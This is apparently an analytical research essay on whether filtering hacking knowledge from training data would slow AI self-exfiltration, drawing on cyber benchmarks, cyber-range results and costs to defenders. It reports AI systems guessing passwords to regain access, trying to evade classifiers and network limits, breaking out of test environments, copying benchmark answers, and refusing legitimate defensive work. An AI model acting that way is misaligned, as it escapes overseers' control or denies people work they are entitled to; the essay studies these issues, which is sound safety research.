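Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5 on tests that cover different parts of a cyberattack. It turned off the safeguards that would normally block this work. In OSS-Fuzz, the model must find a flaw in open-source software with no hint about where it is, then start turning it into an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier model found in an old version of the browser. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives the model the patch for each one. CyScenarioBench, made by the company Irregular, consists of multi-stage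 attacks on simulated networks, where monitoring systems respond and simulated employees may notice suspicious activity.

The last column of the table shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's score towards Mythos 5's:

share of the gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% | 99% |
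| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 trials | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 4.8 was only eight weeks older than Opus 5, judging by the date of Opus 4.8's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5 had no cyber practice, so such practice cannot explain its improvement over Opus 4.8, whatever training Opus 4.8 had received. Outside cybersecurity, Anthropic found the largest gains in programming as an agent, operating a computer and working on long tasks, all of which would also help an intruder.

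General ability helped more with some skills than others. Opus 5 had almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is part of an ordinary programmer's job, but remained well behind at the more specialised task of turning them into exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this shortfall as deliberate, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes the model's weaker cyber offence partly to the training it missed. That explanation is plausible, but the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench still rose from 2 to 99, a large gain in a skill that Anthropic had not specifically trained.

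### Moving through a network

Exploits are mostly used to get into a system. The most relevant results on lateral movement come from AISI, which tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where the agent starts with some access and must move from machine to machine to reach a goal. Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the system card.

The Last Ones range imitates a company network. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Doing Life is a similar network with basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine and signed traffic that an intruder cannot tamper with. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than either Mythos model. Opus 5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower,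 an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access, and that the two Mythos models are similarly capable. So although Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training and trailed Mythos 5 at writing exploits, it was about as good at moving through a poorly defended network. One likely reason is that AISI builds outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords into its ranges, and an agent that understands how administrators set up a network can find and use many of these weaknesses. Filtering out text about lateral movement would leave that understanding in place.

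The result may not extend to networks with active defenders. AISI's ranges record detections, but nobody acts on them, so a noisy intruder does as well as a quiet one. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring that responds, and Opus 5 did much worse than Mythos 5 on it. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so the monitoring may not be the cause.

There is less evidence about detection evasion. Anthropic ran two tests, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, of a model's ability to get around safeguards unnoticed. Opus 5 was stealthier than some recent models but less stealthy than Mythos Preview. These tests are closer to hiding from a developer's oversight than to defeating commercial security software, so they are relevant to self-exfiltration but a poor guide to what an escaped copy could do on someone else's network.

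AISI sees a similar pattern outside Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company, and it scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, without explicit training. AISI bases this view on its reading of a trend across models, not on a controlled comparison.

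### Why this is indirect evidence

Opus 5 was trained on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic lists "classification" among its methods for cleaning and filtering this data. It described the tasks it left out of training but does not mention removing offensive-security text from the pretraining corpus, so Opus 5 may well have been trained on thousands of accounts of computer break-ins.

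Opus 5 had probably read about hacking but had little deliberate practice, whereas the filtered model in the proposal might get plenty of practice without having read about it. Opus 5's scores are good evidence that an agent can become a capable attacker without targeted practice, but they cannot show that it can do so without the text. The scores are even consistent with a filter working very well, since most of Opus 5's skill may have come from reading.

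The comparison is also limited because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models. If Mythos 5 is much larger, its size could explain part or all of the gap in exploit writing. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap comes from the missing cyber tasks.

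The word "deliberately" also leaves open the possibility that a model picks up cyber skills incidentally. Programming tasks can include repairing security flaws, and a model that learns to repair a flaw learns something about how the flaw works. Synthetic data could also pass on some knowledge if a model with strong cyber skills writes part of the next model's training text, even if nobody chose a cyber task. A developer who filtered only web pages would miss knowledge passed on this way.

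Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, would be a useful second case if Anthropic also gave it no specific cyber training, but it is unclear whether that policy continued. The summary of Opus 5's cyber results opens by saying that the model had no such training, and the corresponding summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't say this. Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. That is a big step in two months, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as substantially outperforming Opus 5 on almost all of them. If Anthropic kept the policy, general progress erased the gap between Opus and Mythos models within a few months. If Anthropic dropped it, the result only shows how quickly a developer can add the skill through specific training.

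### How much is remembered

Some success on hacking tests comes from memorized answers, which suggests that offensive-security text matters more than the Opus 5 results imply. Many of these tests reuse challenges from old capture-the-flag contests, where competitors solve security puzzles to find a hidden string called a flag. Players often publish their solutions, which can end up in training data.

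*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a benchmark made from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and 6.3% of the new challenges in five live contests in 2025. The live challenges may have been harder, so the researchers also gave one of the agents the same benchmark challenges but told it not to use anything it already knew about them. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the number solved fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, a drop of 29%.

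This is a rough measure. A model may not be able to ignore something it remembers, which would make the true share of remembered answers higher. The instruction to rely only on its own reasoning could also have discouraged the agent from using ordinary security knowledge, which would make the true share lower. The models are also old by now.

Removing write-ups from the training data would almost certainly lower a model's score on old contests. But part of that drop would occur because the model had no longer seen the answers, and the solution to a puzzle from 2019 doesn't help on an unfamiliar network. A developer who judged a filter by such a benchmark would therefore overestimate how much safer it had made the model.

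The newer results are less likely to come from memorized answers. Irregular wrote the CyScenarioBench scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so Opus 5 cannot have trained on the solutions. Its training data could still have covered the techniques. An attack on a new network may consist entirely of steps that people have described online many times, and testing an unfiltered model cannot show whether it remembered those steps or worked them out.

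However, Lee, Bae and Yun also conclude that earlier benchmarks together suggest models know a great deal about security but struggle to apply it. One of these benchmarks consists of 3,992 technical questions based on contest challenges. If older models were held back mainly by difficulty applying their knowledge, that would explain why general improvements in planning and programming have raised cyber scores so much. It would also mean that a filter removes knowledge, which older models had plenty of, but not the ability to apply it.

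### Working out an attack from general knowledge

A commenter on Ben Moshe's post worried about an AI clever enough to learn hacking from scratch. The case was hypothetical then, but it is now the most serious objection to the third and fourth premises together, because filtering doesn't really remove a skill that a model can reconstruct.

The argument for the objection is that people who build computer systems document how those systems work, and attack techniques mostly combine features documented for legitimate purposes. A model that knows these features can try a combination, see what happens and change its approach. Much of hacking gives the immediate feedback this requires, because an attacker can see whether a program crashed or a password worked. Post-training on programming teaches the same cycle of trying and correcting.

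Some attacks take almost no reasoning to devise. When an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service during internal use at Anthropic, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A filter could remove that idea only by also removing all the advice against using common passwords.

An agent can't deduce everything that filtering removes. For example, the makers of a security product choose what it reports, and a model can't derive their choices from the principles of computing. It could experiment, but an intruder usually gets no signal that it has been detected. Detection evasion is therefore the technique an agent is least likely to work out for itself, while lateral movement through a carelessly run network is probably among the easiest.

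The other reply is that an agent that has to rediscover a technique will use more tokens than one that remembers it. Each attempt on AISI's ranges had a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that higher limits would improve the results. The extra tokens might not matter for an agent with permission to run for days. But an agent acting secretly inside a company has to do its extra thinking and failed experiments on the developer's machines, where they may attract attention.

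Both replies support a weaker version of the premise. A filter could make attacks slower and clumsier, especially where hiding is essential, without making them impossible. How much slower is unknown, because the models that have demonstrated network attacks were probably all trained on text about such attacks.

### Reading what the filter removed

An agent doesn't have to remember or reinvent a technique if it can open a page that describes it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use the removed knowledge when given it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers of the kind their filter targets. The questions had to be trivial for a non-expert who had seen the abstract but hard for one who hadn't. The models were tested both with the abstract (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

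The filtered model scored almost at chance without the abstract, but only slightly below the unfiltered model when given it. One paragraph of text therefore made up for most of what the filter removed, at least on questions that the paragraph answered. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may need both a relevant passage and some background knowledge in the model's weights.

The test was easier than a real agent's task in one way, because the researchers supplied exactly the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory around it. A real agent would first have to realise what it didn't know, then find a source, decide whether to trust it and adapt it to the system it was working on. A model that has never read about a subject may not know what to search for. But the tested models were small and had no training in following instructions, so today's agents should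 be much better at using what they read.

The CTFusion experiments give some idea of how agents use a real search engine. When Lee, Bae and Yun added web search to one of their agents, its success rate on old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In 63 of the 71 cheating attempts they counted in its logs, the agent copied the flag from a public source, once by installing the benchmark's own software package and reading the answer there. In the other 8, it found a write-up and followed the method. An intruder in a company's network would have no published flag to copy, so the increase exaggerates how much web search would help.

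Looking things up is normal practice in security. Lee, Bae and Yun point out that human competitors usually begin a challenge by searching for similar flaws and known techniques, and that nobody regards this as cheating. An unfiltered model also has to look up anything discovered after its training data ends.

### Adding another safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to stop models from using information that had been filtered from their training data but appeared in their input. They used circuit breaking, a form of further training that, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations for hazardous text and preserves those for harmless text. It is meant to take effect whenever the subject comes up, whatever the source of the information.

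Models with both safeguards were less likely than models with filtering alone to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer. They also better resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples and attacks that manipulate the activations directly. But no defence in the study held up when the researchers trained the model further on the removed subject and then showed it the abstract.

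That last result is less worrying for a closed model, because an agent usually can't retrain itself. It matters more that when O'Brien and colleagues took models protected only by circuit breaking and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A developer who added circuit breaking and then continued to train the model on harmless work could lose the protection without noticing. Like unlearning, circuit breaking would have to be applied last, so earlier versions of the model would lack it.

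Circuit breaking would also be harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A coding agent can do its job without reading about dangerous viruses, but it regularly reads security warnings, server logs and guides to configuring a network. A safeguard that disrupted the model whenever it read about persistence might also disrupt it while it was setting up a web server. The experiments covered only biology, so they don't show how serious this problem would be.

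O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little to what a person could do alone, because anyone able to give the model that tool could use it directly. This is reasonable for misuse, but it does not apply to self-exfiltration, where the agent itself needs the information.

### Ben Moshe's forecast

Ben Moshe expected filtering to gain time because models would become dangerous before they could learn hacking as they worked or invent it without help. The forecast looks wrong about learning from text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could already use a fact removed from their training data when a passage supplied it, while they were still far too weak to replicate themselves.

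Ben Moshe could fairly reply that picking an answer out of an abstract is not the same as learning a technique. Testing a filtered agent on an attack with and without a browser and technical documents would settle this, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. However, frontier agents routinely learn to use unfamiliar software correctly by reading its documentation, so they could probably learn attacks the same way.

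The forecast about invention is harder to judge, since Opus 5 had probably read the relevant text, but its progress is relevant to how long any delay would last. The number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 in eight weeks, with no deliberate training. If a filter set an agent's skill back by the equivalent of one or two model releases, the delay would now last months. Ben Moshe wanted the extra time for safety research. A few months would be useful, but that is much less time than a proposal that assumed these abilities were far off would suggest.

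A filter could have another benefit that doesn't depend on the forecast. An agent that doesn't know how intruders hide has to search for that information, and a developer can record the search. The developer could then notice the agent looking for some of the knowledge it would otherwise already have, provided that somebody checks the records and that a suspicious search stands out among thousands of innocent ones.

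### Why internet access matters

Whether a filter achieves anything therefore depends heavily on what the agent can read. Suppose that *r* is the chance that an agent can find the missing information when it needs it, and that finding it restores the lost skill completely. Then

benefit of the filter = (1 − *r*) × (success rate with the knowledge − success rate without it).

Suppose an agent succeeds at an attack 40% of the time with the filtered knowledge and 10% without it (these numbers are invented). If the agent can't look anything up, the filter lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points. If it can find what it needs nine times out of ten, the filter lowers the rate by only 3 points. Cutting off the internet without filtering leaves the knowledge in the agent's weights, so a developer needs to do both to keep attack knowledge from the agent.

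The filter and the network restriction are not independent, though. An agent needs a connection to copy its weights to an outside computer over the network, and an open connection also lets it search the web for the filtered techniques. If the restriction holds, the weights can't leave by that path anyway. If it fails completely, the agent gains both abilities at once, so the filter stops helping when the developer most needs a second line of defence.

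Filtering can help most in cases between free internet access and no way to reach the internet. An agent may be working on an isolated network where another machine has a connection. To reach that machine, it has to move through the network unnoticed, so it needs the skills before it can look them up. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 had this kind of problem. Filtering might have made it harder for them, although they could still have solved it by reasoning. In another intermediate case, an agent can reach a few approved services but can't search freely.

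Restrictions on internet access can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the four known break-ins by Claude models during security tests to a misconfiguration that left the supposedly offline test environment connected to the internet. One break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and the company did not find it until August. A developer relying on both a filter and an internet restriction could go months without knowing that the restriction had failed.

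While monitoring its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic saw the model occasionally try to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely try to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. They were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. Even a very low rate can produce many attempts when a company runs its agents constantly.

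Agents can also read sources other than the internet. Computers come with manuals for their own commands, and companies keep internal guides to their networks, from which an intruder would learn more about the local defences than from a general account of hacking. Agents can leave notes for later ones, as the small models in Anthropic's household-device study did to pass on what they had learned about installation. A developer cannot withhold all of this material from an agent whose job is to run the systems it describes.

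O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could use this dependence on outside information by keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access. The same filtered model could then serve all users. To limit self-exfiltration, a developer could similarly open the database only for particular internal tasks. An agent doing unrelated work would then have neither the knowledge nor an easy way to get it.

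The developer loses control over what an agent can read once a copy is running on an outside computer, because the copy can read whatever that machine can reach. Persistence on other people's machines and lateral movement through their networks become useful mainly at this stage, when filtering has the least effect. Filtering could still slow a copy that has to hide before it has had time to read, but it is most likely to help earlier, while the agent is inside the developer's network and the developer can still limit what it sees.

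## What filtering would cost defenders

The fifth premise is that the gain in safety outweighs the loss to people who defend computer systems. Nobody seems to have measured that loss. Doing so would mean giving defenders a model trained without offensive-security text and seeing how much their work suffered. Any estimate has to start from what defenders do and how much of it depends on knowing how intruders behave.

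### Jobs that depend on knowing how intruders behave

Malware analysts take malicious programs apart to find out what they do, including how they start again after a reboot and how they avoid security software. Persistence and detection evasion are therefore a large part of their subject. Detection engineers write the rules that trigger alarms in security software. A rule describes the traces a technique leaves, so an engineer who knows only one version of the technique will write a rule that misses the others.

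Threat hunters search a network for intruders who have set off no alarm. The only sign may be a slight oddity, such as an administrator's account logging in to a machine it has never used before, and hunters need some knowledge of lateral movement to see why that matters. Once somebody has found an intruder, incident responders have to trace every machine and account the intruder reached and close every way back in, because the intruder needs only one. Penetration testers would probably lose the most from a filter, because their job is to attack systems.

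Defensive security work is close to attacking, as OpenAI's access rules show. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists malware analysis and detection engineering among the tasks GPT-5.5 will do for vetted defenders. Even for them, OpenAI's safeguards block malicious requests involving stealth or persistence. Because OpenAI judges each request as it arrives, it can allow a question about how malware persists and refuse a request to build something that persists. A pretraining filter can't make that distinction, since both answers draw on the same training text.

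Defenders would lose less in jobs where they can give the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions almost as well as unfiltered ones when given the relevant abstract. A malware analyst can similarly give the model the program being analysed, along with MITRE's catalogue or a security company's report. A threat hunter would lose more, because the model has to detect something nobody has pointed out, and it is unlikely to look up a technique without a cue.

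The harm a filter does to defenders is therefore tied to its benefit. If models make good use of documents they are given, a filter hinders defenders little, but it also does little to hinder an agent that can get the same documents. Filtering works best where defenders can supply the text and the agent cannot reach it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a separate database for trusted users, which would be one way to arrange this.

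### Finding bugs in source code

Much of the publicity about AI and cyber defence concerns finding flaws in source code, which requires less knowledge of persistence and evasion. Many flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check the length of an input, and a model that programs well can find a lot of them without knowing how intruders hide.

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at this without deliberate cyber training. Opus 4.8 had no such training either, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, which then ran on Opus 4.8, had helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Both models' training data probably included plenty about hacking, so a filtered model might not do as well. But a filter for persistence, lateral movement and evasion would keep most writing about programming mistakes. Ben Moshe's longer list,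 which includes known vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them, would hurt defenders more.

Some knowledge of attacks helps even with bugs, because someone has to judge whether a bug is dangerous. The security company VulnCheck notes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. A model that knew less about exploitation would probably send them more false alarms.

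### What the defensive work is worth

The best-documented effort is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its Mythos models since April 2026. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and its published running count of candidate flaws stood at 37,966 on 2 November. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck questions how that rate accounts for duplicates and findings that Anthropic later withdrew.

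On the same date, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed but only 217, about 4%, as fixed, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck criticised the small number of fixes. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes.

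The count understates the benefit because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The open-source figure has also improved. By 30 November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

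Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies a shortage of people to check findings as the bottleneck. As long as flaws are found faster than people can check and repair them, a model that found somewhat fewer would hurt defenders less than the drop in total findings suggests.

Few figures exist for the work on intrusions that a filter would affect most. Anthropic mentions a bank where Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. The other good example is Hugging Face's response to its break-in, which is also the best-known case of models refusing to help a defender.

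### When models refuse to help

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the material to frontier models run by commercial providers. The analysis involved submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

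Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that had directed the worm in Anthropic's household-device study, and ran it on its own machines. The model reconstructed the order of events, listed the login details the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would usually have expected. Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen login details weren't sent to an outside provider, which would have been a reason to use an open-weight model even if no provider had refused. Hugging Face adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advises other companies to have their own capable model ready before an incident.

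The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought heads of security would recognise this difficulty before any other part of the story. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of the problem, though it uses older models. It analyzes 2,390 requests that students made to language models during an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders doing what the competition asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%, for an overall refusal rate of 12.2%.

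| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students said they were authorised or belonged to a defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% otherwise). Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick. They add that a person can take a refused task elsewhere, whereas an autonomous defensive agent may leave it undone.

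These refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers' software counted any response containing a phrase from a set list as a refusal. The list included warnings about misuse, so the software could count a response that gave a warning and then helped. In a check of 200 responses, the software classified 50% as refusals and human judges classified 35%. That sample evidently contained more refusals than the full set, so we can't use the difference to correct the rates exactly.

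More importantly, the study measures whether models will help, not whether they know how. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) found in *Abliterated, but Better?* that open models altered to refuse less were not consistently better at security tasks, which fits the view that willingness and skill are separate. A filter would also hinder different tasks than refusals do. Students met the most refusals when hardening systems, but a filter aimed at attack techniques would leave much of the advice on secure settings in the training data.

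In some ways, a model's ignorance would be worse for a defender than its refusal. Someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a filtered model might give a confident wrong answer, like the model trained without medical text that described bone cysts as bacteria. A developer can also turn off refusals for people it trusts, but it can't give them knowledge the model never had. Still, a filtered model without refusal safeguards would at least have read Hugging Face's logs, and it might have helped somewhat if given the right documents along with them.

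### The case for teaching agents to hack

The strongest opposition to withholding offensive knowledge comes from Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They begin with the economics of crime. A tailored attack used to take an expert's time, so attackers saved it for valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of small targets at little cost, and most attempts can fail. An attempt is worth making if

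chance of success × value of a success > cost of the attempt.

If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $5,000 (invented figures), the attacker makes money as long as more than one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. Zhuo and colleagues argue that such frequent failure won't keep criminals from using these tools, because phishing kits and other criminal tools were also unreliable at first and still made money.

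They also argue that safeguards on models won't stop such attackers, who can use open-weight models or build their own. They apply this argument to filtered training data in particular, because many attacks come from reasoning about a system and not from remembered text, and agents can pick up new information while working. They add that a filter has to catch everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

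Much of this agrees with the evidence on the third and fourth premises, but the conclusion is about human criminals. At those prices, a criminal can fail 4,000 times for each success and still profit. An agent trying to get its weights out of a well-monitored company may be caught at the first mistake, so a filter that only made it clumsier could help. The economic argument applies better to an agent that has already escaped and is spreading across neglected machines, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences for it.

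Zhuo and colleagues conclude from the failure of safeguards that defenders must be able to predict attacks. Existing defensive tools look for flaws but are poor at showing which ones an attacker would use and how. Companies have long hired penetration testers to find this out, and only AI agents could do the same work at the scale of AI attackers. This is the most persuasive step in their argument, and it counts against the fifth premise because these agents would need the skills that filtering is meant to weaken.

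How much filtering would hamper defenders depends partly on how many models need to know persistence and evasion techniques. Zhuo and colleagues don't want every model to have offensive skills. They propose better tests covering every stage of an attack, and agents that learn by practising in simulated networks, where a program can check whether an attack worked. They would confine these agents to isolated, closely audited environments and use what the agents discover to train separate defensive models, which developers could release. The plan doesn't require general-purpose coding agents to know how intruders hide. The defensive models would still need to recognise persistence, however, so separating them from the offensive ones would run into the same problem as labelling documents for a filter.

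The plan also depends on the isolation holding, and it did not hold for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. That incident is evidence that the strict network isolation Zhuo and colleagues called for in their proposal, published five months earlier, is hard to achieve.

They also answer the objections that AI progress may stall and that hacking is unusually hard to teach, since good data on real attacks is scarce and agents handle specialist tools badly. Both objections look weaker now than in February. The best score they could cite on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in large programs, was 28.9%. Anthropic now puts the best models above 85%.

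### Whether a filtered model would write insecure code

A commenter on Ben Moshe's post objected that a filtered model would write insecure code, which would affect everyone who uses software, not only security staff. The commenter pointed out that people deploy model-written code on the internet without expert review, and that some flaws let criminals take control of the machine. At best, a filtered model would warn users that it couldn't write secure code, and the commenter expected people in a hurry to ignore the warning.

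Ben Moshe agreed to keep material on common vulnerabilities but replied that writing safe code and attacking it take quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know the usual mistakes and how to avoid them. They rarely need to know how attackers get past operating systems' built-in protections, because these work automatically. In Ben Moshe's view, records of particular past flaws are also of little use for writing new code, but they help people attack systems that nobody has updated. Ben Moshe also doubted that examples of unsafe code make a model's own code safer, since the model might imitate them, and suggested checking this with an existing test of secure coding.

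The reply is convincing when the task is writing a web form, especially if the filter covers only persistence, lateral movement and evasion. It is less convincing for the agents that now set up servers and networks. Giving each account as few permissions as possible and dividing a network into separate parts are largely defences against lateral movement. A model could learn these as rules without learning what they prevent, but it might then drop a rule whenever the rule interfered with a task.

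Such a mistake could also defeat the purpose of the filter. An escaped agent spreads most easily through badly configured machines, so a filtered model that misconfigured many machines would make it easier for other agents to spread. The secure-coding test that Ben Moshe suggested would detect insecure code but not a poorly segmented network.

### Keeping the knowledge and limiting access

AI companies have mostly chosen to leave the knowledge in their models and control who can use it. One method is to put a classifier between the model and the user. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, including lateral movement, and pass them to Opus 4.8. A defender whose request is flagged still gets help, but from this weaker model.

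Anthropic said the safeguards were stricter than ideal but would trigger, on average, in under 5% of sessions. Most customers don't work in security, so the average is a poor guide to how often the safeguards would trigger for those who do. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's classifiers had rerouted routine incident-response and forensic tasks during initial testing. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often. They allow the model to look for flaws in source code but block penetration testing, so they too treat bug-finding as safer work.

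Verification programmes relax these limits for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. One removes the system-level safeguards from OpenAI's general models for defensive work, and the other provides specialist models for authorised testing. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its own programme with Project Glasswing in October to make three levels of access.

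The burden falls on people outside the programmes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The Next Web reports that when the US government restricted Fable 5, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter saying the restriction deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real risk.

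Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. These products suit a company that wants its code checked but would be less useful to an incident responder, because investigating a break-in means asking questions that the products' designers may not have foreseen.

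Ben Moshe proposed instead that specialists train their own narrow models. Cisco's small security models and those described in *Primus* come close to this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber does not, because OpenAI built it on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber answers 95.0% of requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for ordinary Sol and 2.0% for Sol with the safeguards removed for vetted defenders. That test measures willingness more than skill, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Building on a general model gives defenders a very capable tool, but the developer still has a powerful general agent with knowledge of how to attack.

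| Measure | What defenders lose | Does it limit the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Everyone loses built-in knowledge, and vetting can't restore it | Yes, if the model can't look up or work out what is missing |
| Classifiers | People whose work resembles an attack get refusals or a weaker model | Only while the model's work passes through them |
| Verified-user programmes | People who can't get approval keep the ordinary limits | No |
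| Restricted models such as Mythos 5 | Everyone outside the chosen group loses direct access | No |
| Filtered general model with a separate specialist | Defenders have to switch models, and a small specialist may be less capable | The general model, but not the specialist |

Most of these measures were designed for misuse and do little about self-exfiltration. A classifier is a separate program, so a copy of the weights on another computer would run without it. A developer can also apply classifiers to its own agents' work, but these would restrain the agents only while they stay on its servers. Vetting customers doesn't change what the model can do. It can add some risk when it gives customers access to models with reduced safeguards, since OpenAI warns that running such models carries extra dangers "whether from misuse or misalignment".

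A developer could therefore combine filtering with restricted access, using a filtered model for its ordinary internal agents, which often have wide permissions, and keeping an unfiltered one for vetted defenders under closer supervision. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested might let the developer produce both versions from one training run. Fewer agents would then have attack skills, but some danger would remain because the unfiltered model would still be on the developer's servers.

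The developer's own security team would also need the unfiltered model. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes. A company that did this work with weaker tools could miss security gaps that its own AI agents could then find.

### Developers who do not filter

Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had released a model that would do the work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that the company had tried American models first. If American developers filtered their models and Z.ai did not, defenders would have another reason to make the same choice. They would still have a capable model, so defence as a whole would lose less capability than any one developer's filtered models would. Companies whose rules or customers forbid Chinese models would have only the filtered ones.

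Attackers could also use the unfiltered models. Filtering by a few developers does little to prevent misuse once a comparable unfiltered open-weight model is available, and defenders who keep using filtered models would face attackers using models trained on the removed material. For self-exfiltration, however, a company's filter affects what its own model can do whether or not other companies filter theirs, so a developer worried about its own agents has a reason to act alone.

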